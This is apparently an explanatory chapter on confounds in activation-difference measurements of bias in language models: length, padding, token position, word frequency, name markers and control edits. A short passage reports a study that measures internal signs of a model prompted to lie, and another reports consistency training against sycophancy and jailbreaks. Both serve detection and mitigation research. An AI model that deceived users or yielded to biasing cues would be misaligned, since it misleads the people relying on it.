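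**The changed token.** Moving the reading position from the full stop to the changed word affected more than the result before the first layer in Vicidomini's study of true and false sentences. Vicidomini compared how well the sentences could be told apart along a single direction and by a classifier that could use the whole activation. At the full stop, the classifier's AUC was 0.094 higher on average. At the changed word, it was only 0.016 higher, so truth looked almost one-dimensional. Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the word itself. Reading at the changed token can therefore make a feature look simpler than it is. It isn't possible for an inserted note, because the clean input has no corresponding token.

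When both inputs in a pair share the same ending, the researcher can record activations at every token after the edit, matching tokens from the end of the text backwards. This gives several displacement vectors per pair and shows whether the effect depends on the token. The vectors from one pair are not independent, so ten tokens from one pair provide much less evidence than ten pairs.

An average over all tokens hides how much the shift varies between them. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that prompts written to steer a model change its activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The average also includes tokens before the edit, where the displacement must be zero. If the biased input has 120 tokens and the average includes a 20-token note, the note's own activations make up a sixth of that average.

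The first token can also make the mean activations of two inputs differ just because the inputs have different numbers of tokens. If its activation has 14 times the typical norm, it contributes 14/5 = 2.8 typical norms to a mean over five tokens but 14/6 = 2.3 to a mean over six, a difference of almost half a typical norm. Leaving the first token out of the average prevents this.

For most measurements, the last few tokens of a shared ending are the best place to compare activations, provided the two inputs have the same length.

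### Exchanging markers with equal token counts

The simplest way to get equal lengths is to swap markers that have the same number of tokens. "He" and "she" are usually one token each, so every other token keeps its position. The whole sentence has to be tokenized with the studied model's own tokenizer to get the count, because small details change how a word splits. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2, where "Weddings" at the start of a text becomes three tokens ("W", "edd" and "ings"), while "weddings" with a space before it is a single token.

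Inputs with the same number of tokens in one tokenizer may have different numbers in another. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used inputs of equal length to study the memory of AI assistants. In one experiment, accuracy was 21% when the record that supported the right answer was missing and 88% when they put it back, but only 28% when they inserted an irrelevant record instead, with the total length held equal. So the record's content mattered, not just the addition of a record. However, they counted tokens with an OpenAI tokenizer, and one of the five models they tested was Qwen3-8B, which has its own tokenizer. A small mismatch in length could hardly explain a gap of 60 points in accuracy, but it could matter when someone subtracts activations.

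Requiring equal token counts also restricts the choice of markers. Common names are more likely to be single tokens than rare ones, so keeping only single-token names can leave out many names from some social groups.

"Not" has no natural one-token counterpart. A researcher studying negation can put another one-token word in the same place, as in "The Sun is not hot." and "The Sun is very hot." The token counts then match, but the displacement is the effect of "not" minus the effect of "very". Repeating the comparison with "still", "also" and "now" shows how much the result depends on the substitute. The dependence is large if the displacements point in quite different directions.

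### Padding the shorter input

Padding means adding filler tokens to the shorter input until the lengths match. Turner and colleagues did this when they made steering vectors by subtracting the activations for a prompt such as "Hate" from those for "Love". They padded the end of the shorter prompt and subtracted position by position. Spaces worked well as filler. When they needed a neutral prompt for the other side of the pair, repeated spaces worked best and the end-of-text token worked notably poorly. They judged the vectors by how well they steered the model, not by how purely they measured a concept, but a filler isn't neutral if choosing a different one changes the result.

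The filler's position also matters. Filler at the end can't change the activations of earlier tokens, because no token attends to later ones. It makes the two lists of activations equally long, but the last real word of the shorter input is still at an earlier position. Filler placed before the position where activations are read makes the positions match, and it takes a share of the attention, as a real note would.

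The padding that software adds when it processes several texts at once does not normally control for length, because the software masks it so that real tokens give it no attention. Masked padding makes the arrays the same shape without changing how many tokens each word attends to. It can also cause an error, because a script that reads the last entry of an array padded at the end will record the activation of a padding token instead of the last word.

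Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used visible filler to test whether a possible sign of lying was only an effect of length. The measure, residual rank, describes how widely the activations within one input spread over different directions. For each layer, Nyoma arranged the activations of all tokens in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure the matrix's size along its main directions, from largest to smallest. Residual rank is the share left over after the first eight:

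RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

The score is the average over layers. It depends on length by construction, because a text of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight singular values and therefore a residual rank of zero.

Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 20 geographical facts. The honest prompts were short questions, while the prompts for lies included a role-play instruction and were longer. Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of each honest prompt until it was as long as the matching prompt for a lie.

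| Prompt | Mean residual rank |
|---|---|
| Honest, original length | 0.160 |
| Honest, padded | 0.179 |
| Lie | 0.238 |

The padding closed 0.019 of the original 0.078 gap, so length accounts for about a quarter of it. The lie still scored higher than the padded honest prompt for all 20 facts. Nyoma concludes that the gap comes from deception, not length.

The test shows that length, as this filler represents it, doesn't explain the whole gap. But a quarter may be too low an estimate of length's share. Copies of the same token probably have similar activations, so they add fewer new directions than the varied words of a role-play instruction would. The rest of the gap could also come from the role-play wording, which the padded prompts lack. The estimate can't be applied to displacement vectors, where length's share could be much larger or smaller, because residual rank measures the spread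 within one input, not the direction or size of the difference between two.

### Aligning shared endings

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a shared ending to train models to ignore biasing cues. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired ordinary multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user favours a wrong answer, for example "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Their method, activation consistency training, changes the model so that its activations for the altered prompt move closer to the original model's activations for the clean one. The quantity it minimises is

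average over layers and matched tokens of ‖h(altered) − h(clean)‖²

Before any training, this is the average squared length of the displacement vectors.

The first test of the idea involved no training. It copied activations from the clean run into the altered run at every layer and every prompt position, with padding in front of the shorter prompt so that the two lined up from the end. Gemma 2 2B then avoided following the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing activations at only one intermediate layer gave 65%. With this alignment, activations from padding or other clean tokens replaced those of the user's remark, so the full replacement comes close to deleting the remark and provides little evidence about which positions carried its effect.

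Irpan and colleagues found that matching activations at all positions during training made the model behave erratically, so they matched only the longest shared ending, which is the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. This run always contains at least one token because every prompt ends with the same end marker. It can include the whole question if the added text comes first, but it is short if the added text comes last. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the matched part as, in practice, the end of the chat template, the fixed text that a chat system puts around each message.

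This alignment guarantees each subtraction compares two copies of the same token, but the copies can still be at different positions. A 12-token remark at the start moves every token of the question 12 places later, and each of those tokens can also attend to the remark. This may not matter for training, since a model should ignore both the remark and the length it adds. But in a measurement, the effect of the added length would count as an effect of the user's opinion.

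Aligned endings work better when the two inputs also have equal lengths. For a judge model, the clean input could have a neutral note with as many tokens as the biasing note in the other input, and both inputs could then end with the same sentence, such as "Give the answer a score from 1 to 10." Every token of that sentence then has the same identity and position in both inputs.

### Matching lengths across the dataset

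When matching the lengths within each pair would make the sentences unnatural, a researcher can instead balance the lengths over the whole set, so that the biased input is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. If the length effects are equal and opposite, they cancel in the mean displacement, but they remain in the individual displacements and make the pairs appear to agree less than they do.

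Equal average lengths on the biased and clean sides don't guarantee that the effects of length cancel. With equal attention weights, adding 20 tokens to a 20-token text halves each original token's share of attention, while adding 20 tokens to a 200-token text cuts it by only one eleventh. If the biased text is longer in a short pair and the clean text is longer in a long pair, the two effects won't offset each other. It is safer to balance which side is longer separately among short texts and among long ones.

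Repeating the analysis within groups of equal length also helps. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) gives an example, though it concerns a model's output scores rather than its activations. Velmurugan tested whether telling a model to love a certain animal makes certain numbers more likely, and whether telling it to love those numbers makes the animal more likely. Two small Qwen3 models split numbers into separate digits, so Velmurugan tried averaging each number's score over its tokens. The scores in the two directions then correlated at 0.097 in one model and 0.233 in the other. After a correction for the number of digits, the correlations were −0.049 and −0.032, so the positive link had come entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

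If every biased input is longer than its clean partner, length perfectly predicts the bias label within each pair, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects on the activations without additional inputs.

### Measuring the effect of length with neutral text

The additional inputs can be clean texts with neutral insertions of several lengths, in the place where the biasing note would go. Subtracting the activations for the original text from those for each lengthened version gives a displacement that contains no bias. If d(m) is the mean displacement for a neutral insertion of m tokens, the shift per token between lengths of 10 and 40 is

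[d(40) − d(10)] / 30

Using two insertions, instead of one insertion and none, removes the constant effect of having any note at all.

The shift per token is unlikely to be constant, though. With equal attention weights and an original text of 100 tokens, the insertion's share grows more slowly as it gets longer:

| Tokens inserted | Share of attention | Share per inserted token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.95% |
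| 10 | 9.1% | 0.91% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 0.83% |
| 40 | 28.6% | 0.71% |
| 80 | 44.4% | 0.56% |

Drawing a straight line between the values for 10 and 40 tokens gives 15.6% at 20 tokens, close to the correct 16.7%, but multiplying the five-token figure by 16 gives 76% at 80 tokens instead of the correct 44%. The neutral lengths should therefore include the length of the biasing note, as well as some shorter and some longer lengths. The results at the other lengths can then be used to check whether the estimate at the note's length is plausible.

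Neutral text has its own meaning, which also affects d(m). A sentence about the weather may move the activations toward weather, and a longer one may move them further. Averaging over several unrelated texts at each length reduces this problem. If texts of the same length give very different displacements, content matters more than length and the estimated shift per token means little.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested length in this way for elements of Python. For each element, such as a "for" loop, he averaged the activity of OpenCoder-1.5B's neurons (units inside the feed-forward blocks) over code where the word has its usual function, and subtracted the average over code where the same word appears in another role, for example in a comment. The result is close to a mean displacement, though the prompts are not written as minimal pairs. He then compared prompts with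 different amounts of padding code before the element.

Across 31 elements, a median of 2.4% of the neurons were sensitive to length, but the figure was 55% for "with" statements and 49% for "for" loops. Part of this sensitivity came from Wilam's method, which rescales each neuron according to its usual activity in the fifth of the prompt that contains the element. Padding often moved the element into a later fifth, where the scale was different. When Wilam kept the original scale, the figures fell to 40% and 31%.

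The direction was more stable than the individual neurons. With the scale held fixed, the lowest cosine between results at different amounts of padding was 0.97 for "with" and at least 0.88 for all eight of the elements most sensitive to length. A study that names particular neurons therefore needs to control length more closely than one that reports only a direction. The range from 2.4% to 55% within one model also means that finding little effect of length on one feature is weak evidence that length has little effect on another.

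## Word frequency and other properties of the words exchanged

Two markers with the same number of tokens can still differ in how often they appeared in the model's training data. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English Wikipedia. If the biased input always contains the rarer marker, the mean displacement combines the effect of rarity with the effect of the social group.

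### How frequency affects activations

A token's starting vector, or embedding, changes during training mainly when the token appears in the text. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in the training data with one that occurs about a million times, and estimates that the rare token's embedding receives at most a hundred-thousandth as much training signal. The gap is probably smaller in models that use the same vectors to predict the next token, because training then also adjusts the vectors of absent tokens. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that frequent tokens also tend to have shorter embeddings than rare ones.

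Frequency also affects how a tokenizer divides a word. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied 3,757 US first names. The median white male name occurred 28,455 times in Wikipedia, and the median Black female name occurred 1,566 times. BERT's tokenizer kept 62% of the white male names as single tokens, compared with 8% of the Black female names.

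Wolfe and Caliskan then put every name into the same 1,000 sentences. In all four models they tested, the activations of rarer names varied less from sentence to sentence, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.76. Displacements built from rare names may therefore agree better across templates for reasons unrelated to any group. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed the lower variation to models overfitting rare names, based partly on a second measure. Wolfe (2022) reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that the result from this second measure disappeared after he corrected a bug.

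Frequency can also affect how certain a model is about the next word. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that models are worse at copying rare tokens from earlier in a text, so a model may be less sure of a rare name that is due to appear again. Models also have built-in tendencies toward common words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces one to a fixed vector added just before the prediction. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found another in five of eight models, where a few unusually large coordinates of the activation favour frequent tokens in any context. If exchanging a name changes those coordinates even slightly, they could strongly affect the displacement and its cosine with other vectors.

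### Bias scores that follow frequency

Valentini and colleagues tested how far frequency can distort a standard measure of gender bias in static word embeddings. For a word x, the measure is

bias(x) = average cos(x, female words) − average cos(x, male words)

One study shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context, and trained new embeddings on the result. No word could have a real gender association in the shuffled text, yet frequent words still scored as male. A score based on counting which words occur together did not clearly depend on frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), changing how often "he" occurred, while keeping "she" almost constant, reversed the order in which words ranked by gender bias.

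These experiments used static embeddings, so the size of the distortion may be quite different in a language model. But researchers still use the same word pairs. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, derived a gender direction for four recent models from nine of the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. They left out Mary–John because they wanted to test the direction on 470 first names. In Llama-3.1-8B, a name's position along this direction predicted its usual gender with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the whole activation.

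The direction clearly carries information about gender, but it may also carry information about word frequency, because "he" is more common than "she" and male names are more common in text than female names. An and colleagues acknowledge that frequency and token count affect how models treat names, but did not control for either.

### First names: group, token count and frequency

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) asked whether models treat names differently because of the demographic group a name suggests or the number of tokens it has. They chose 686 first names, with up to 30 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and three token counts. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer, and generated millions of questions with new wrong answer choices.

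For each name, An and Rudinger recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Each name's profile consisted of BERT's rates for 736 words. To compare two sets of names, they averaged three random profiles from each set and assigned every name to the set with the nearer average. If the model treated both sets alike, about half of the assignments would be correct.

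In BERT, nearly all comparisons came close to 100%, both between groups with the same token count and between token counts within the same group. One exception was single-token Asian names, where male and female profiles were indistinguishable. The results were weaker in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, where some sets had only eight to twelve names.

An and Rudinger showed that group and token count each have an effect that the other does not explain, but they did not hold frequency constant. They found that single-token names were more common in the training text, so their comparison of token counts is partly a comparison of frequencies. Two groups of single-token names can also differ in frequency. The profiles describe the model's answers, not its activations.

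Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, added a control for frequency. Of nearly half a million first names, they found only 4,052 that were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers they tested. Among 7,469 common names, after adjusting for frequency and number of letters, they found that the odds of at least one tokenizer encoding a name as a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names as for female ones, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white ones. Their frequencies count people on Florida's voter register, so some of the remaining difference may arise because texts mention men and white people disproportionately often.

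They then matched 200 pairs of names within the same group and gender. One name was a single token in all three models they studied, and the other had two or three tokens. To find close matches, they minimised

|Δ log count| + 0.25·|Δ letters| + 1.5·|Δ race share| + 1.5·|Δ gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

Here Δ is the difference between the two names, and a share is the proportion of people with a name who belong to the group. Each prompt gave the same facts about an applicant or patient and ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei took the probabilities of various adjectives at an intermediate layer and weighted each probability by the adjective's strength, on a scale from −5 to 5.

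On average, single-token names scored higher for promise (by 0.131), competence (0.072), clinical concern (0.059) and trustworthiness (0.051). Most of this difference came from Qwen3-4B, where the gaps were between 0.154 and 0.366. The gaps were only 0.002 to 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Ministral-3-3B single-token names scored lower for trustworthiness. A correction from one model may therefore not suit another.

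By contrast, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no visible effect of token count. They had five small models choose which of two names best fitted a sentence, 300,000 times in all, and the models tended to prefer popular names. This is fairly weak evidence against a token-count effect, because Bhetwal and colleagues judged it from a graph and left token count out of their statistical model. They also drew names only from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and 2010s, which excludes most of the rare names that tokenizers split into several pieces.

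### "Black" and "white" as colours or races

Some markers have several meanings, and the model may not use the one the researcher intends. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Their prompts asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

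To find out which meaning the model had represented, they copied the activations for "black" and "white" into another prompt, a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over layers.

| Markers in the original prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
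| "Black" and "white", no clarification | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", stated to be colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the words "black" and "white" without clarification scored almost exactly like colours. Subtracting the activations for "white" from those for "black" would therefore mostly measure the difference between two colours. In the base model, the same subtraction would measure a mixture of colour and race, so comparing the two displacements would not show whether alignment had reduced racial bias.

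A small racial component would also not mean that the answers were fair. In a larger version of Llama 3, the aligned model linked "black" with the negative word in 91.4% of these prompts, compared with 64.1% for the base model and 50% for an unbiased model. With names instead of colour words, the aligned model's figure was 38.5%.

The simplest remedy is to make the meaning clear in both inputs, for example with "a Black colleague" and "a white colleague". Many publishers capitalise "Black" but not "white", so capitalisation is another property to check. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) avoided ambiguity by choosing target words whose main sense accounts for at least 70% of their recorded uses. That rule would exclude many group markers. Using names instead would introduce other associations, with age, class and region.

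### Emotional tone, formality and plausibility

Emotional tone can vary with both group and frequency. Using a 25-word list, Wolfe and Caliskan found that rarer names from minority groups were closer to unpleasant words in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness. With an eight-word list, the correlation was −0.021, and in GPT-2 it was near zero with both lists. It is therefore better to check the tone of markers with more than one word list, and preferably with human ratings too.

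When the tone comes from the surrounding words, the researcher can remove those words. Bao and Srikumar (2026) did this in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, using pairs of stories about how long an event seems to last. They made one version without the cue words, which named or evaluated the feature under study, and another that only paraphrased the stories, as a control for the effect of rewriting. Most of the effects persisted without the cue words and after adjustment for 15 properties of the wording and meaning.

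Formality and dialect often differ between groups as well. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts in African American Vernacular English with equivalents in Standard American English. The African American Vernacular English texts had 0.07 more tokens per word on average, and the models' next-token predictions were less certain for them in 93% of the pairs. Forcing the models to process single characters did not remove the gap in certainty. Equal tokenization therefore doesn't make a formal marker comparable to an informal one, so a study of group markers should pair "gentleman" with "lady" and "guy" with "gal".

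How plausible a name is depends on the sentence. Bhetwal and colleagues used names from the 1980s and the 2010s, with sentences about a 45th birthday and about starting high school. If one group's names are mostly older, they will fit the birthday sentence better, regardless of the group they suggest. Choosing both groups' names from the same decades reduces this problem. Putting every name into every sentence gives both groups the same contexts, but it doesn't make the names equally plausible in each sentence.

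### Choosing comparable markers

The first step is to match markers on token count and on the logarithm of their frequency. Wolfe and Caliskan observed frequency effects mainly on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1,000 uses to 10,000 is as large as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. The counts should come from text like the model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, but an open collection can substitute for it. Wolfe and Caliskan had only part of XLNet's training text, but their counts still had a rank correlation of 0.792 with whether its tokenizer kept a name whole. A simple count overstates the frequency of names such as "Grace" and "Mark" because it includes other uses of the word.

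If one group's names are usually rarer, a set matched on frequency will contain that group's most common names and the other group's rarer ones. Results from this set may not apply to the groups' other names.

The second step is to use many markers per group, because any one name may be associated with a celebrity or a fictional character. The number needed depends on how much the displacements vary between names.

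Where close matches are scarce, the third step is to balance the differences so that they average to zero. In the Wikipedia counts from Valentini and colleagues, "man" is 1.87 times as common as "woman", but "male" is 0.64 times as common as "female" and "boy" is 0.88 times as common as "girl". The geometric mean of these three ratios is 1.02, so the frequency differences nearly cancel. Adding "he" and "she", with a ratio of 3.36, would undo the balance.

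### Balancing six pairs of names

The names and counts in this example are invented. All the names have the same number of tokens, and group A is the clean side of each pair. The model's activations have two known coordinates, one for group and one for frequency. Changing from group A to group B adds 2 to the group coordinate, and each tenfold increase in frequency adds 1 to the frequency coordinate. The frequency gap is log₁₀(count for B) − log₁₀(count for A).

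| Pair | Count for A | Count for B | Gap | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvel → Ozimi | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −3 | (2, −3) |
| Merron → Liseko | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | −2 | (2, −2) |
| Jolvan → Ranuve | 100,000 | 1,000 | −2 | (2, −2) |
| Selbin → Dakire | 100,000 | 10,000 | −1 | (2, −1) |
| Brenvik → Yumela | 10,000 | 1,000 | −1 | (2, −1) |
| Odrin → Teshan | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | (2, 0) |

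The average gap is −9/6 = −1.5, so group B's names are typically about 32 times rarer. The mean displacement is (2, −1.5). Its length is 2.5, and its cosine with the group axis is 0.8. Mistaking this displacement for the group's effect would overstate the effect's size by a quarter and get its direction wrong.

Pairing the same twelve names differently can't help, because the average gap depends only on the two groups' averages. The researcher has to change the names. Suppose that three new pairs replace the first three:

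| New pair | Count for A | Count for B | Gap | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennod → Nerali | 1,000 | 10,000 | +1 | (2, 1) |
| Hostin → Zavire | 10,000 | 100,000 | +1 | (2, 1) |
| Walmer → Imoket | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | (2, 0) |

The six gaps are now −1, −1, 0, +1, +1 and 0. Their average is zero, and the mean displacement is (2, 0). As with balanced lengths, the individual displacements still differ in direction. The cosine between (2, −1) and (2, 1) is only 0.6.

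In this set, each group happens to have one name with 1,000 uses, three with 10,000 and two with 100,000, so pairing names of equal frequency would make every gap zero and every displacement (2, 0). Matching the groups' frequency distributions is also safer than matching only their averages. If the effect of frequency simply adds to the group's effect, matched distributions make it cancel in the mean even when it isn't linear in log frequency.

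### Estimating a frequency direction

The fourth step is to add pairs of names from the same group that differ only in frequency, such as two group A names with 1,000 and 100,000 uses. Their displacement estimates what frequency does by itself. For several such pairs, the frequency direction is

f = average of [h(common) − h(rare)] / [log₁₀ count(common) − log₁₀ count(rare)]

Pairs with large frequency gaps are best, because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise. The names should come from both groups, with a separate estimate for each group. If the two estimates differ a lot, frequency affects the groups differently and a single correction won't work.

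If they agree, the researcher can multiply f by the average gap between the groups and subtract the result from the mean displacement. In the unbalanced set of six, f is (0, 1) and the corrected displacement is (2, −1.5) − (−1.5)·(0, 1) = (2, 0).

A more drastic method is to project out the frequency direction f, which deletes the displacement's entire component along f. This can also delete real bias. Suppose the model represents group B's names as less familiar than equally common names from group A, so that the group's true effect is (2, −1). The original six pairs would then give a mean of (2, −2.5). Subtracting the part due to the frequency gap correctly leaves (2, −1), but projecting out f leaves (2, 0), which omits the bias toward treating group B as unfamiliar.

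*Double-Hard Debias* (2020) uses projection to reduce gender bias in static embeddings. The method tries removing each of several main directions before it removes gender, and keeps the choice that leaves gendered words hardest to tell apart. That criterion suits removing gender, but it favours directions that contain gender as well as frequency, so it is unsuitable for measuring bias. Estimating f by comparing all common names with all rare ones is a similar mistake, because f will contain the group difference if most of the common names belong to one group.

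Whether to remove the effect of word frequency depends on the research question. Valentini and colleagues regard the difference in how often texts mention men and women as a type of bias in itself. Similarly, a job applicant with a rare name is affected by the model's whole reaction to the name, including any part caused by its rarity. A study of fairness therefore has reason to report results both for a set of names balanced for frequency, which isolates the association with the group, and for a representative set, which measures what people with those names encounter.

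### Testing on unseen markers

The last step is to test the result on names that were not used to produce it. Nayeem and Rafiei estimated the gap between single-token and split names from 100 of their pairs and subtracted it from the gap in the other 100. This removed between 73% and 97% of the gap, depending on the task, so most of the gap was common to names in general.

To check a mean displacement, the researcher can compute the vector from half of the names in each group and measure where the remaining names fall along it. The two groups should separate, but within each group the common names should not fall consistently to one side of the rare ones. If they do, either the vector still includes an effect of frequency or the effect of group overlaps with that of frequency. The same-group pairs can help distinguish these explanations.

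## Control edits that separate the bias from the edit itself

Matching the markers' length and frequency removes two known confounds, but nobody can list every way an added note changes an input. Wang and colleagues mention that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. A control edit can match many of these at once. It resembles the biasing edit in length, position and form but carries no bias, so subtracting its displacement from the biasing edit's displacement leaves what the biasing content adds.

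### Opposite notes with similar displacements

In a simplified example, a judge model's activations have two known coordinates, one for the presence of a note and one for the reviewers' verdict. Any note shifts the activations by (3, 0). Favourable content adds (0, 1), and unfavourable content adds (0, −1). Compared with the input without a note, the displacements are

favourable note: (3, 1)

unfavourable note: (3, −1)

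The favourable and unfavourable displacements, (3, 1) and (3, −1), have a cosine of (3·3 − 1·1) / (√10 · √10) = 8/10 = 0.8. The cosine is high because both include the displacement of a neutral note, (3, 0), so a researcher who saw only the cosine might conclude that the model treats praise and criticism as nearly the same. Subtracting the neutral displacement from each leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Subtracting the unfavourable displacement from the favourable one gives (0, 2), which reflects only the difference in content.

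More generally, if the note's own effect has length p and each verdict adds an opposite effect of length v at right angles to it, the cosine is

(p² − v²) / (p² + v²)

It is 0 when the two effects are equally long, 0.8 when the note's effect is three times as long, and 0.98 when it is ten times as long.

The wording of opposite notes needs some care as well. "Unhelpful" has a prefix that "helpful" lacks, and often an extra token. Four versions of the note can balance this, as with the guidance on the order of options: 87% of reviewers found the answer helpful, 13% found it helpful, 87% found it unhelpful, and 13% found it unhelpful. The content difference is then

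½[h(87% helpful) + h(13% unhelpful) − h(13% helpful) − h(87% unhelpful)]

The separate effects of the numbers and adjectives then cancel, although "13% found this unhelpful" is an unusual way to praise an answer.

### Writing the control edit

The easiest way to write a control edit is to replace only the part of the biasing note that carries the bias. For "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful.", one control is "87% of reviewers read this on Tuesday." It keeps the number, the subject, the sentence structure and the full stop. The researcher rewords the control until both notes have the same number of tokens.

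The control should have the same position, line breaks, brackets, capital letters and register as the biasing note. For example, the control for "Reviewers hated this!!!" could be "Reviewers opened this!!!". If the control were a calm sentence, the difference in activations would also include the effects of the exclamation marks and informality.

How much the control shares with the biasing note determines what the subtraction removes:

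| Control edit | What it shares with the biasing note | What remains after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | Length, place, punctuation | Everything the note means, and the fact that it is readable |
| Unrelated sentence | Also grammar and register | The mention of reviewers and their verdict |
| Same topic, no verdict | Also the reviewers and the number | The verdict |
| Opposite verdict | Also the fact that reviewers gave a verdict | The difference between the two verdicts |

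The best control depends on which effects the researcher counts as part of the bias, so it isn't always the closest one. For example, any mention of reviewers might make a judge model stricter. A control sentence about reviewers removes that effect from the result. If the researcher counts the effect as part of the bias, an unrelated sentence is the better control because it leaves the effect in.

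A control edit can match the biasing edit in length but still differ in vocabulary. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, studied illusory correlation, the tendency to see an association that the data don't support. They gave nine models 39 statements about two groups of animals. One group did 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other did 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were identical. On average, the models chose a teammate from the smaller group 15% of the time, while an unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

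Mai and colleagues then added a reminder to compare proportions, which raised the figure by 8 to 22 percentage points in three open models. To see what changed inside these models, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, which people can often interpret. With the reminder, the total activity of features for negative behaviour rose by 9.0% to 16.7%. These totals were summed over all tokens, so a longer prompt could raise them by itself.

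Mai and colleagues made two checks. The first used averages per token instead of totals and led to the same conclusions. The second used a placeholder reminder of about the same length as the actual one. It only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. The placeholder changed the ratio of positive to negative features less than the actual reminder did, or changed it inconsistently, though the paper shows these results in a graph, without exact figures. Added length and the presence of some instruction therefore don't explain the whole shift.

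The real reminder, however, contains words such as "NEGATIVE", "harmful" and "careless", which can activate features for negative behaviour whether or not the model follows the advice. The same problem affects another task in the study, in which models judged whether two events were connected. The reminder for that task told the model to outline alternative explanations and weigh evidence, and the features that rose most were about those same activities. A better control would use the reminder's vocabulary without its advice, for example "Some statements are positive (helpful, kind) and others are negative (harmful, careless)."

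When the biasing edit swaps a word or rewrites the prose instead of adding a note, the control has to be another rewrite. *Compared to What?* (2026), which compares models' outputs, pairs each edited text with a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens. Without this matching, an edit that changes 3% of the tokens will look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 20%, and an extensive edit will look harmful next to a light paraphrase.

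*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) used a control edit to check a steering vector. The biasing notes attributed a wrong answer to a source, while each control note was a plain factual statement in the same position, padded to the same length. Steering with the direction computed from the control notes flipped 0% to 2.9% of answers across five model families, so extra tokens and formatting could not account for the much larger effect of the original direction. But the control seems to omit both the appeal to authority and the wrong answer, so it can't establish which of the two mattered.

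### Subtracting vectors before measuring lengths

For one item, the subtraction is

[h(biased) − h(clean)] − [h(control) − h(clean)] = h(biased) − h(control)

The clean activation cancels, so the control input replaces the clean input in the pair. Huang and colleagues did the same when they put guidance in both of their prompts. The clean input is still worth running because h(control) − h(clean) measures the size of the note's own effect.

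Brain-imaging researchers have long used the same logic, which they call cognitive subtraction. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* traces it to an assumption called pure insertion, that adding one mental process leaves the others roughly unchanged. The corresponding assumption here is that the verdict adds its effect without changing the effect of the rest of the note. This is unlikely to hold exactly. Even if both notes have the same number of tokens, a word like "useless" may attract more attention than "Tuesday" and so dilute the attention on the answer more. It is reasonable to count that extra dilution as part of the verdict's effect, since the verdict caused it.

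The order of operations matters. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, examined few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of the task and were five to eight times as long as the prompts without examples. He measured how far the examples shifted the activations by

shift = 1 − cos(h without examples, h with examples)

He then replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured the shift again. Across 12 models, the random text produced between 11% (Qwen3 32B) and 79% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the original shift.

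The control changed the study's conclusion. The original shift did not predict how much the examples helped a model (a correlation of 0.20). After Ovcharov subtracted the shift caused by random text, models with a larger remaining shift benefited more (a rank correlation of 0.65). This result is based on ten models, and the correlation falls to 0.50 without one of them. He also points out that random text differs from real examples in grammar and predictability as well as meaning, so part of the shift he attributes to length may occur because the text is nonsensical.

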